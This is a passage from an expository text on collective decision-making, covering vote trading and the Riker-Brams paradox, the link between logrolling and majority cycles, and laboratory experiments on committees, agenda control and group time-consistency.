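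Even when everyone is sincere, a sceptic can say that the party's consistency is only a result of some members' efforts to be consistent. Someone has to notice that the January and June votes rule out the September one, and care enough to repair the record. Buchanan similarly thought that a majority cycle shows only that people disagree.

The best reply is that people who make a group's judgments consistent are often not making their own beliefs consistent. Judge 1 may have to write an opinion holding the defendant liable, and the workers may have to buy a guard that none of them would have chosen. Predicting what these people will do in their official roles requires knowing the group's earlier judgments as well as their personal ones.

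This reply works best when the procedure leaves little room for choice. There are three equally close ways to repair the court's judgments in the contract case. If the rules determine which one the court adopts, its judgments can follow a consistent pattern even when the judges change. If the chief judge chooses each time, the record may be just as consistent, but its pattern will come from the chief judge's aims, just as the pattern in the legislature studied by Ali and colleagues came from the setter's aims.

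The philosopher Carol Rovane agrees that groups can be agents but doubts that their judgments must be built from their members' views. She argues that a group can use the same methods that an individual uses to be rational. If so, the members might ask together what the group has most reason to think, without first forming separate opinions and combining them. The impossibility theorems concern rules for combining opinions that members already hold, so they would not apply to such a group.

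## Models of vote trading

Moen's strategic judge misreports a belief to get a preferred verdict in a single case. Legislators often vote against their own view of one bill to win a colleague's support for another, which political scientists call vote trading, or logrolling. Miller (1999), in *Logrolling*, traces the word to American settlers who helped one another roll felled trees to building sites.

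### Why members trade

Majority voting gives a member who strongly opposes a bill the same weight as one who mildly favours it. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock argued that both members could gain if the mild supporter voted against the bill in return for the opponent's support on a different one.

Suppose three members are considering six public projects, two sponsored by each member. Each project is worth 5 to its sponsor and costs each of the other members 2 in taxes. If everyone votes sincerely, all six fail by two to one. But members 1 and 2 can each agree to support one of the other's projects. Each then gains 5 from one project and pays 2 for the other, a net gain of 3, while member 3 loses 4. If members 1 and 3 and members 2 and 3 make the same kind of deal, all six projects pass. Each member gains 3 from each of two deals and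 loses 4 from the third, a net gain of 2.

Without trading, this committee fails the test that forbids an outcome every member ranks below an available one. Trading lets it pass.

### Riker and Brams's paradox

The same deals do harm if each project is worth only 3 to its sponsor and still costs each of the others 2. Each trader then gains 1 from a deal, and the third member still loses 4.

| Deals made | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
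|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with 2 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| 1 with 2, 1 with 3 | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| All three pairs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each deal benefits the two members who make it, but all three members end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, presented the first well-known case of this kind. They concluded that occasional trading probably does some good but that "when everybody trades, everybody is worse off". In their own example, six proposals would pass without trading, but the trades defeat all six and each member again loses 2. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, work through this example trade by trade.

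The traders ignore the third member's loss from their deal. If each project imposes a loss of 2 on each of the other two members, a deal benefits both traders when each project is worth more than 2 to its sponsor. But the full set of deals benefits everyone only if each project is worth more than 4, the total loss to the other two members. By contrast, John and David could safely trade away their vetoes in the earlier pizza contract example because nobody else had to eat the pizza.

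Buchanan and Tullock had already described a similar loss in a township of a hundred farmers who vote on repairs to local roads and share the cost through taxes. To simplify their example, suppose each farmer uses a different road, and a repair costs every farmer $1 and is worth $60 to the one who uses the road. No repair would pass on its own. A farmer who promises to support 50 others in return for their votes expects to pay $51 for a $60 benefit. But the bargains overlap, so all hundred roads get repaired and everyone pays $100 for the same benefit. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that each farmer would be acting rationally "but the outcome would be irrational". They meant that the result was bad by the farmers' own standards, which is compatible with Buchanan's view that groups have no aims of their own.

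### Why no pair stops alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The pairs in the six-project example are in a similar position. Whatever the other pairs do, a deal adds 1 to the payoff of each member who makes it. If all three deals are in place and members 1 and 2 cancel theirs, their payoffs each fall from −2 to −3, while member 3's rises from −2 to +2. A member who refuses to deal with anyone does worse still, with a payoff of −4 when the other two trade.

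Unlike players in the usual dilemma, the members can make binding agreements. The damage happens because two members can bind each other, but no agreement covers all three.

Buchanan and Tullock thought it highly improbable that the farmers would foresee the result and hold back, because every farmer would have to be willing to hold back if the others did and trust that all the others felt the same way. Miller adds that a coalition may grow one project at a time, so that its early members' gains shrink and finally turn into losses, as in one account of the US tariff of 1930.

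### What could prevent the loss

If all three members agreed not to trade, each would get 0 instead of −2. But the agreement would have to be binding, because any two members could gain 1 each by breaking it. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, show how such an agreement can unravel. Four members of a seven-member committee each sponsor a project. Each sponsor gains 2 if their own project passes and loses 1 for each of the other three that passes. The other three members like all four projects, so all four pass, and each sponsor gets −1. The sponsors then trade votes so that every project fails and they each get 0. Two of them trade back to revive their own projects, which gives them +1 each and the other two sponsors −2. The other two then do the same, and all four sponsors are back at −1.

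A party leader could forbid harmful deals but might not want to, depending on who belongs to the party. In the six-project example, a leader who cared equally about all three members would block every deal, because the traders' combined gain of 2 is smaller than the third member's loss of 4. A leader responsible only for members 1 and 2 would encourage them to trade, even though member 3 would lose. Casella and Macé describe a 1982 model by Koford in which party leaders make trading beneficial, but votes in that model are exchanged for a form of money, and the leaders are assumed to be benevolent and to cooperate with one another.

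The committee could also hold a single vote on all six projects. Every member would lose 2 if the package passed, so all three would reject it. If the projects were worth 5 each, all three would accept it. But the committee would have to forbid amendments, because two members would always vote to remove the third member's project.

Who puts the package together also matters. An agenda setter who wanted all six projects could present three bills, each containing one project from each of two members. Every bill would pass by two to one, with the same result as if all three pairs had traded. Câmara and Eguia, whose 2017 work Casella and Macé summarise, showed that a setter can do this even if each member has only one project, by splitting the projects into halves. They also found that, for a broad range of preferences, the setter's best agenda leaves a majority of voters no better off than voting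 issue by issue.

Buchanan and Tullock considered handing the decisions to an expert or an agreed formula, such as a rule about when a road needs repair. They thought this could work for a set of similar questions but not for everything a government decides. They pointed out that the problem would disappear if the majority had to compensate the minority. In the six-project example, two traders who gain 1 each cannot pay the third member 4. If the projects are worth 5, the traders gain 3 each and can afford the payment. Requiring compensation would therefore stop the harmful deals and allow the beneficial ones.

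### The link with majority cycles

In an appendix to *The Calculus of Consent*, Tullock claimed that majority cycles disappear where logrolling is the norm. But in the following years, several scholars proved that if a majority trades votes successfully, there must be a majority cycle. The six-project example contains such a cycle.

| Projects built | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
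| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge and school | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Bridge only | +3 | −2 | −2 |

Members 1 and 2 prefer building both the bridge and the school to building neither. Members 1 and 3 prefer building the bridge alone to building both, and members 2 and 3 prefer building neither to building the bridge alone. So as soon as the deal to build both is made, member 3 can propose dropping the school, and member 1 has a reason to agree.

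Peter Bernholz proved the link in 1973 for two issues with two options each, and Joe Oppenheimer had stated the basic result in a 1972 paper. Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* gives a short proof for any number of issues and options. It assumes simple majority rule, an odd number of voters who are never indifferent between two packages, and separable preferences, meaning that a member's view on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. This rules out, for example, a member who wants a bridge only if the road to it also passes.

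The proof is easiest to follow when every issue is a yes-or-no question. If nobody trades, the result follows the majority on every issue. Any other package goes against the majority on at least one issue, so a majority would prefer the same package with that issue reversed. The no-trade result is therefore the only possible Condorcet winner. If a majority prefers some traded package to the no-trade result, then every package loses to another one. There are finitely many packages, so repeatedly moving to one that beats the current package must eventually lead back to an earlier package, which completes a cycle.

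This lets an observer detect cycles that the minutes don't record. Suppose the members of a majority have separable preferences and knowingly trade votes to reach a package they all prefer to the no-trade result. Majority preferences over the packages must then be cyclic, even if the legislature never voted on the other packages. Miller found it ironic that students of American politics emphasised logrolling while dismissing cycles as a mathematical curiosity.

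The inference from vote trading to a cycle depends on a majority preferring the traded package. In a committee of three, any two traders are a majority, so every deal that benefits both of them implies a cycle. In a larger body, two members can change the result by trading even if most of their colleagues dislike the change. David Koehler claimed in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that the conditions for trading and for cycles are logically equivalent, but Bernholz objected that the claim was too general. In *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading* (1977), Schwartz showed that trading does not necessarily imply a cycle and can lead a committee away from an outcome that no winning coalition would replace.

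Casella and Palfrey give an example with five members and three bills, A, B and C. Passing all three is the Condorcet winner. The table shows how much each member gains or loses from the bills that would pass at each stage.

| Latest trade | Bills that pass | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| 2 with 3 | C | −3 | +4 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
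| 4 with 5 | A, B, C | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| 1 with 3 | A | +4 | −7 | +1 | −1 | +4 |

Trading stops there, although members 2, 4 and 5 would prefer all three bills to A alone. Member 2 helped start the trading and ends up with −7.

### When trading stops

Each deal changes which votes are decisive and may make new deals possible, so trading could in principle continue forever. Casella and Palfrey studied when trading stops. They treat votes as paper ballots that members can exchange before a final vote on each proposal, so nobody can break a promise. Preferences are separable, and any number of members can trade, provided that the trade would make all of them better off if the final vote took place immediately. A distribution of ballots is stable if no such trade remains.

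In one model of vote trading, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable distribution of votes, whatever the starting point. If every available trade has some chance of happening next, the members will reach a stable distribution with probability one. If only pairs can trade, and they exchange only the votes needed to change a result, every sequence of trades ends.

The proof gives each member a score, found by multiplying the number of ballots the member holds on each project by how strongly the member feels about it, then adding the results. When projects are worth 3 in the six-project example, each member starts with a score of 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14. In each deal, a member gives up a ballot on a project they rate 2 for one on a project they rate 3, so their score rises by 1. The number of ballots is fixed, so scores can't rise forever. But trades among larger groups can lower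 a score. In the seven-member committee, the sponsors' scores fall from 5 to 4 when they defeat all the projects and rise again as they trade back, so those trades can repeat endlessly.

Who can trade with whom partly determines whether trading stops at a good outcome. If only pairs can trade, the six-project committee can stop with all six projects built and every member 2 worse off. If all three members can trade together, they will undo that result. Casella and Palfrey proved that when any group can trade, every stable result is Pareto optimal, meaning no change could help one member without hurting another.

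A Pareto optimal result can still be very lopsided. Suppose members 1 and 2 trade support for each other's projects and ignore member 3. They gain 2 each and member 3 loses 8. Trading then stops, because member 3 has nothing to offer that would make either of them better off. If members 1 and 3 had traded first, member 2 would have lost 8 instead. The committee's budget would therefore depend on who reached a deal first, and an observer who took it as evidence of the committee's goals would be misled.

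Trading also does little to help a committee find a Condorcet winner, because the Condorcet winner, if there is one, is always the result the committee would reach without trading. Casella and Palfrey proved that trading always ends at this winner when there are only three members or two proposals.

More foresight doesn't solve the problem. In a model Casella and Macé describe, traders judge each deal by where the whole chain of trades will end, yet members may still be unable to reach a stable distribution of votes. Trading also can't end at the Condorcet winner, because the members who make the first trade must prefer the final result to the result without trading. Casella and Macé consider this degree of foresight improbable in practice, and laboratory evidence counts against it.

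Real members also know less about one another than these models assume. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) models voters who must decide whether to offer a trade to an anonymous partner whose preferences they don't know. Legislators also usually can't hand over their ballots, so if one bill comes up before another, the member whose bill passes first can break the deal. Casella and Macé cite a model by Carrubba and Volden in which patient legislators keep their promises because anyone who breaks one loses support for later bills. The same threat could sustain deals like those in Riker and Brams's paradox, since each pair still gains from its own deal.

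## Laboratory experiments on committees

Theorems about cycles, agendas and vote trading take the members' preferences as given. In a real legislature nobody can observe these preferences directly, and strategic members hide them. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning preferences to participants and then watching how they vote.

### Paying people to disagree

Experimenters usually pay each member according to what the committee decides. Someone who will earn $20 if the committee picks option A, $10 for B and $2 for C has a reason to rank them ABC, even though the letters stand for nothing. Other members get different schedules, so the experimenter knows exactly how the members disagree. If the options are points on a grid, each member has an ideal point and earns less the further the committee's choice is from it. In one design, a member earned 1,000 tokens (one euro) for a choice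 at their ideal point, about 800 for one 20 units away and about 210 for one 100 units away.

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, found that committees with large payments at stake behaved quite differently from those with small payments. They questioned the political relevance of experiments whose subjects had little reason to care about the result. The reward doesn't have to be cash, though. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, used a nonmonetary reward and got results that compared well with those from paid committees.

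### The flying club

One early series of experiments grew out of a real vote. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) describes how a large flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about which of these was best. The club was to decide by majority vote at one more meeting, and Levine and Plott, who were both members, had a chance to shape the agenda.

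Their theory concerned how an agenda groups the options. Condorcet's three voters, who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, illustrate the idea. Suppose the committee first votes on which group of options to keep, and each member supports the group containing their favourite.

| First vote | Group kept | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} against {C} | {A, B} | A beats B | A |
| {B, C} against {A} | {B, C} | B beats C | B |
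| {A, C} against {B} | {A, C} | C beats A | C |

Whoever groups the options therefore chooses the winner.

The club followed the agenda and chose the fleet that the agenda's designers intended. Plott (1986) recalled in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that this was one member's favourite fleet and that the rest of the club didn't know about the plan. But one meeting couldn't show that the agenda caused the result. The theory was untested, its authors knew little about the other members' preferences, and the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway.

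A questionnaire after the meeting revealed some of those preferences. Levine and Plott then paid laboratory subjects so as to roughly reproduce them, with changes that made it harder for the agenda to influence the decision. Letters stood for a smaller set of fleets, each subject knew only their own payments, and the agenda had the same mathematical structure as the club's. When the experimenters changed the agenda and kept the preferences fixed, the decisions changed. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concluded that controlling the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range of circumstances was.

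Plott pointed out that applying these results to the club assumes that the members' preferences were close to those in the laboratory, and that the members turned their preferences into votes as the subjects did. Experiments with other preferences can address doubts about the first assumption. The second is a theory of behaviour, and Plott thought that how far to trust it was unavoidably a matter of judgment.

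### Committees with and without a core

Fiorina and Plott admitted, in a passage quoted by Hersch and Houser in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, that they had suspected formal models had little to recommend them except logical rigour. They changed their minds after a few pilot experiments.

Each committee had five members and chose a point on a grid. Discussion began from a point at the edge that nobody liked. When the experimenter called on a member, that member could propose a new point or propose to stop, and the committee decided by majority vote. Members could learn how their colleagues ranked the proposals, but not how much money those colleagues stood to earn.

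In one version of Fiorina and Plott's experiment, a member's ideal point was the core, the point that no majority would vote to replace. The committees' choices clustered around it, and the core predicted them better than any other model the researchers tried. In another version, the researchers moved that member's ideal point slightly, which left no core. By McKelvey's theorem, a series of majority votes could then lead almost anywhere, but the choices still clustered in the middle and were only slightly more spread out.

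The procedure mattered even when there was a core. Earlier experimenters had ended discussion as soon as one proposal had beaten five others. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed the result in 17 of 40 committees if the members had otherwise behaved the same way.

A single decision doesn't show whether a committee would decide differently next time. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) therefore had each committee decide repeatedly, using two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of ideal points. The choices drifted away from the core over time. Once again, removing the core made no noticeable difference.

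For a larger follow-up, the same author recruited 240 people in Cologne, nearly all of them students, who formed 48 committees of five. Each committee made 20 decisions. For each decision, a computer picked a member at random, who could propose a new point or keep the current one, and the committee voted on any proposal. Members could see how much each point would pay each member, but they couldn't talk.

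Half the committees had a core at member A's ideal point. In the other half, A's ideal was 15 units away and there was no core. The experimenter also varied the level of conflict by moving the other four ideal points outwards. Twelve committees took part in each version.

| | Average move between decisions | Spread of a committee's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low conflict, core | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| Low conflict, no core | 9.4 | 13.9 |
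| High conflict, core | 24.9 | 40.7 |
| High conflict, no core | 27.5 | 44.3 |

Removing the core clearly didn't cause chaos, but it may have had some effect. Under low conflict, the average move was more than 50% larger without a core, and a gap at least that big would arise by chance only about 5.5% of the time if the core made no difference. The other three comparisons showed no sign of an effect, but with twelve committees on each side, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

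The high-conflict committees moved three to four times as far as the low-conflict ones, but their opposing ideal points were also three to nearly four times as far apart. Relative to the size of their disagreements, the committees were about equally stable, so the experiment doesn't show that sharper conflict makes a majority more erratic beyond this difference in scale.

Committees chose the exact core less often than the theory predicts, in only 35 of 240 decisions under low conflict and 55 of 240 under high conflict. In theory, once A has a turn to propose, A proposes the core, a majority accepts it, and the committee stays there. Fifteen of the 24 committees with a core reached it at least once, but only three then kept it to the end.

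The members of these committees were paid on the same terms throughout, and their payments added up over 20 decisions. A committee could therefore have moved back and forth deliberately to share the money more evenly, which would be a consistent policy over the whole session. An observer who treated each decision separately would instead conclude that the committees had no stable goal.

### Fairness and the uncovered set

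The choices in the follow-up leaned towards member E, who had the most to lose from the core. Under high conflict, the core paid A 1,000 tokens and E only about 100. In a quarter of all decisions, the proposer proposed a point that would pay them less than the current one, and most of these proposals came from members other than E. Committees were also more likely to accept a proposal if it raised the lowest payment.

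These patterns suggest a concern for fairness, but they could also reflect self-interest. The same five people made all 20 decisions together, so a member might have been generous in the hope of getting something back. Mistakes may have played a part in the earlier experiments. Fiorina and Plott noticed outlying members pleading for the committee to move towards them, and found that subjects often wrongly assumed everyone had the same payment schedule.

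The main rival explanation is that outcomes fall in the uncovered set, which contains the options that beat every other option directly or through one intermediate option. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, describe two studies of it by the political scientist William Bianco and colleagues. In the first, a reanalysis of eight earlier experiments, about 94% of the outcomes were in the uncovered set. In the second, a new experiment, the share ranged from 59% to 100%, depending on the ideal points.

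The uncovered set can't explain why committees leave a core. The core in these experiments beats every other point, so no other point can beat it, either directly or through an intermediate. The core is therefore the only point in the uncovered set, and a committee that leaves one also leaves the other. Without a core, the uncovered set and fairness both predict choices near the middle, so the clustering there doesn't tell the two explanations apart. Fairness explains more of the evidence overall, but its predictions are much less precise.

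### Proposers and subcommittees

The Cologne follow-up also measured how much members gained from controlling the proposal. A member who took control earned, on average, 51 to 160 tokens more than in the previous decision, depending on the version. A member who kept control for a second turn gained only about 10 more. By contrast, the agenda setter in Ali and colleagues' theorem can keep gaining from extra rounds.

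This is only indirect evidence against Ali and colleagues' theorem. The computer drew a new proposer each time, so nobody could plan a series of proposals. Every decision also paid out, whereas the theorem's voters reason backwards from a single final result. But the proposers' proposals were, on average, some distance from the ones that would have earned them the most, and they didn't get closer with practice. This suggests that real setters may not take everything they could get.

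Someone can also steer a committee without making any proposals. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) played an administrator who wanted a group of ten to choose a particular option out of fifteen. They couldn't change anyone's preferences, but they could split the group into two subcommittees of five and give each a list of seven options. The remaining option, which everyone liked least, was the default. Each subcommittee picked one option by majority vote, and the whole group then chose between the two.

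In one arrangement the target was option B. A majority of the whole group preferred option A to every other option, so A would normally have won. The administrator sent A to a subcommittee in which a majority preferred G, and sent B to a subcommittee in which a majority preferred B to everything else on the list. The final vote was therefore between B and G, and B won all six times.

Across five such arrangements, the target won 27 of 30 final votes. Random choice would have picked the target about twice. None of the targets was A, so in those 27 cases the group adopted an option even though a majority preferred another one on the original list. The two groups of ten repeated each arrangement three times, so these are not 30 independent tests.

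This method requires detailed knowledge of the members' preferences. In a second version, the administrator needed to know only which option each possible chair liked best. The administrator appointed a chair who favoured the target and gave the chair the sole right to second a motion, which amounts to a veto. The target won only 10 of 30 final votes. Plott and Merlob had expected 12, because the chair's veto often left several options in the core and the subcommittee could settle on any of them.

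The subjects also thought the more effective method was fairer. In a questionnaire, 55% called it fair and 80% thought its results reflected the members' preferences accurately, compared with 15% and 25% for the version with a powerful chair. They apparently objected to the chair's visible privilege but didn't notice how members and options had been assigned, which had decided the result.

The subcommittees chose an option in their core in 108 of 120 decisions, much more often than the Cologne committees did, possibly because members knew only their own payments and couldn't tell who was doing badly. The two designs also differed in other ways, including the number of options and whether every member could make motions.

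Not knowing each other's payments may also explain why nearly all members voted sincerely, since they could hardly predict how their colleagues would vote later. They supported the option that paid them more in 1,422 of 1,505 votes, and most of the exceptions were harmless votes for the default.

### Trading votes without a contract

In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, 225 people formed committees of three and voted on three projects, one after another. Members had full information about one another's payments. Each project gave a different member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. If all three projects passed, everybody gained 2 points.

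These members had to vote for someone else's project and hope for a favour in return, whereas the traders in Casella and Palfrey's models could exchange ballots. Selfish members would never trade on these terms. The last project benefits only one of them, so the other two would reject it whatever had happened before. With no later favour to hope for, the two members who don't benefit from the second project would reject it too, and the same applies to the first.

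In some sessions a chair chose the order of the projects, and in others the computer chose it at random. Some committees voted openly and others in secret. The table shows how often members voted for a project that lost them points.

| Project | Secret, random order | Secret, chair's order | Open, random order | Open, chair's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Second | 22% | 32% | 40% | 51% |
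| Third | 10% | 20% | 15% | 28% |

Members clearly traded votes, and they did so more often when they could see who had helped them. Under an open ballot, the member whose project passed first went on to support the second project about 40% to 50% of the time if its sponsor had helped, and about 5% of the time otherwise. Support fell for later projects because their sponsors had fewer or no favours left to offer.

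Controlling the order therefore helped the chair, although it wouldn't if all members were selfish. Chairs put their own project first 61% of the time, and more often as they gained experience. Members whose projects came last sometimes withheld their support, but not enough to deter the chairs. The chairs weren't purely selfish either. In secret ballots, chairs whose projects had passed first supported the third project 48% of the time, compared with 13% for other members in the same position.

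Fischbacher and Schudy reshuffled the committees after every set of three votes, for twelve rounds, so nobody could build a lasting reputation. Legislators who work together for years have more reason to return favours, so the experiment probably understates how much they could trade. It also tested only projects that benefit everyone if they all pass, so the results don't show whether members would recognise a case like Riker and Brams's paradox and stop trading.

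### Choosing how many votes to require

Most experimenters impose a voting rule, but Hoffer and Niederjohn let 17 groups of five choose their own. They were testing Buchanan and Tullock's argument in *The Calculus of Consent* that requiring more votes protects people from decisions they dislike but makes agreement harder to reach, so a sensible group weighs the two effects against each other.

Each group played nine rounds. The five members first decided how many of them, from one to five, would have to approve a decision. A randomly chosen member then proposed points on a grid. Each member started the round with $30 and lost money for every unit between the chosen point and their ideal point. The group also paid a fee for each vote that the proposer collected. The table gives the average number of votes that members wanted to require.

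| Loss per unit of distance | $2.00 fee per vote | $1.00 fee per vote | $0.50 fee per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| $0.25 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| $0.50 | 2.31 | 2.66 | 3.66 |

Members asked for stricter rules when votes were cheap, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect. They responded less to the danger of a bad decision, and with a $2 fee, a fivefold increase in the loss per unit hardly changed the average rule they asked for. In seven of the nine conditions, the average member wanted a rule requiring less than a majority, and no group chose unanimity.

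The groups failed to agree in 7 of 153 rounds, each time under a rule that required three or four votes, and every member received nothing for those rounds. Payments could not fall below zero, so no agreement could have left anyone worse off, and these rounds fail the test that forbids an outcome worse for everyone than an available one. However, Hoffer and Niederjohn found that the group could not have improved on any proposal in the experiment for some members without hurting others.

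The experiment shows that people respond to these costs when told the dollar amounts, but it can't show whether members of a real board correctly judge the burden of long arguments and the risk of a bad merger.

### From paid strangers to standing institutions

Fiorina and Plott argued that a model's success in the laboratory doesn't guarantee success outside it, but that failure in such a simple setting raises serious doubts about using the model anywhere. By that standard, the experiments count heavily against the idea that majority decisions can end up anywhere among the options when there is no core. They also show that an agenda or a division into subcommittees can determine the result while preferences stay the same.

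The experiments do not measure how often real preferences form cycles, because the experimenter chooses the preferences. They also leave out much of what happens in a standing body, whose members persuade one another, invent new options and answer to people outside the room. Fiorina and Plott excluded private meetings and uncertainty about the consequences of a decision from their experiments, and they recognised that members might behave differently if a vote were one stage in a longer game.

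Airport committees are a rare case where laboratory results can be compared with a working institution. From 1968, airlines at four busy American airports met in committees to divide the limited number of take-off and landing slots. They reached the required unanimous agreement every six months for a decade. After the government deregulated the airlines, officials asked Plott whether the committees would obstruct competition.

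Plott and his colleagues David Grether and Mark Isaac attended meetings and ran experiments with values scaled down from estimates for Washington's National Airport. Most of the subjects were adults, and the experimenters preferred people with links to the aerospace industry. Committees with the same preferences divided airport slots differently when the experimenters changed what would happen if talks failed. Members pressed for equal shares, so airlines that should have expanded didn't and inefficient ones stayed.

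The airlines couldn't pay one another for slots within the committee, so a slot did not necessarily go to the airline that valued it most. Wentworth and Lorell expect this kind of waste when members hold vetoes and have no contract. The experimenters also tested an auction followed by trading, which handled these problems more efficiently. The real committees had begun to deadlock by 1982, and in 1986 the government let airlines keep their existing slots and trade them in a market.

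The airport study is more convincing than a laboratory result alone because the researchers also had detailed transcripts of three real meetings, and Plott thought a reader could probably have worked out the committees' logic from those. The study shows one way a standing institution differs from a laboratory committee, because the airlines themselves recommended a different way to decide when their committees stopped working.

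## Experiments on consistency over time and between reasons and conclusions

The airlines' committees had to reach a new agreement every six months, but many boards and legislatures make plans that run for years. A group fails one coherence test if it reverses such a plan merely because time has passed. Groups whose members differ in patience have trouble passing this test, even if every member passes it individually.

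### Members who differ in patience

A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit at 90% of its worth if it comes one period later, and at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if it comes two periods later. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind between two options just because both are now the same amount of time nearer.

Suppose a pair has one member with a discount factor of 0.5 and another with 0.9, and chooses whatever gives the higher total utility.

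| Option | Value to member with 0.5 | Value to member with 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 after one period | 7 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| 10 after one period | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 14 after two periods | 3.5 | 11.34 | 14.84 |

The pair prefers 10 now to 14 one period later, but prefers 14 after two periods to 10 after one. The impatient member wants the 10 in both cases and the patient member wants the 14. In the first case, the impatient member loses 3 by waiting and the patient member gains 2.6. Delaying both options by one period halves the impatient member's loss to 1.5, but reduces the patient member's gain only to 2.34. If the pair plans to wait for the 14 and repeats its calculation once the 10 is available, it will take the 10. Economists call this pattern present bias.

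Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that other ways of combining utilities have the same problem. If each member has a constant discount factor and no two members have the same one, any smooth group utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is consistent over time must copy the preferences of a single member.

A compromise factor of 0.7 doesn't solve the pair's problem. Suppose someone offers the pair 48 now and 100 after two periods, in exchange for 140 after one period. The impatient member gains 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, and the patient member gains 48 − 126 + 81 = 3. At a factor of 0.7 the offer is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the pair would refuse a swap that both members want. A similar swap exists for every factor between 0.5 and 0.9. With a factor above 0.9, the pair would sometimes wait when both members wanted to go ahead, and with one below 0.5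 it would sometimes go ahead when both wanted to wait. The only factors that avoid these conflicts are the members' own, 0.5 and 0.9.

The theorem concerns groups whose ranking of two options changes when both are moved further into the future. Such a group reverses its plans only if it re-evaluates them at each new date with the same weights for its members. The pair could keep to its plan by agreeing at the start that the impatient member's weight will fall from 50% to about 36% after one period. Jackson and Yariv therefore suggest that groups may need ways to commit themselves. A board that gives every director an equal say at each annual budget meeting has not committed itself in this way.

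Majority voting avoids this inconsistency, because delaying two plans equally doesn't change how any member ranks them. But it can produce a cycle. Suppose a third member with a discount factor of 0.7 joins, and the group votes on two changes to its current plan.

| Plan | Member with 0.5 | Member with 0.7 | Member with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain 48 now and 100 after two periods, lose 140 after one | +3 | −1 | +3 |
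| Gain 20 now, lose 29 after one period | +5.5 | −0.3 | −6.1 |

One majority prefers the first change to the current plan, a second majority prefers the second change to the first, and a third majority prefers the current plan to the second change. Because these preferences form a cycle, the member with the median discount factor can't represent the group's preferences as a median voter would. Jackson and Yariv proved that, if members differ only in patience and can vote on any stream of benefits, cycles arise whenever there are at least three members and no majority shares a discount factor.

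### Subjects acting as planners

Jackson and Yariv also asked 60 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose payments for groups of three. In one pair of questions, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. An early benefit was worth 105, 105 and 80 to the three members, and a later, larger one was worth 32, 144 and 80. When both benefits were delayed, the earlier one was worth 21, 95 and 80, and the later one 6, 130 and 80. More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier benefit in the first question (a total of 290 against 256) and the later one in the second (216 against 196), as someone maximising the total would.

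Across three such pairs of questions, 75% of the subjects showed a present bias and only one was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

The subjects in this experiment didn't have to wait for anything and saw payments that the experimenters had already discounted, which rules out their own impatience as an explanation. The results show that people who try to balance the interests of others make the kind of reversal the theorem predicts. A committee whose members exchange views before voting might still behave differently.

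### Patient groups in France, impatient pairs in Pakistan

In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) put 60 people at the University of Rennes into groups of five for three sessions over eight weeks. Individuals stated what sooner payment they would find as good as €100 four or eight weeks later. Groups answered the same questions about €500, to be shared equally among their members. Before each group decision, members gave their answers in four anonymous straw polls. They then voted, and the median answer became the group's.

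The researchers counted groups and individuals as patient if they insisted on the full later amount in at least four of six questions. By this measure, 83% of the groups and 30% of the individuals were patient. On some measures the individuals' answers shifted significantly as the dates moved, but the groups' answers did not. The researchers also simulated a planner who combined the members' own answers, and this planner was inconsistent too.

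The groups were consistent largely because they were so patient. A group that answers €500 to every question can't contradict itself, and most groups gave that answer nearly every time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether groups that do discount the future would do so consistently.

The groups' consistency doesn't refute Jackson and Yariv's theorem. The group's decision matched the individual's own choice on more than four of the six questions for 78% of patient individuals and none of the impatient ones. The groups became consistent by following their patient members, and the theorem implies that some members' time preferences must be overridden in this way.

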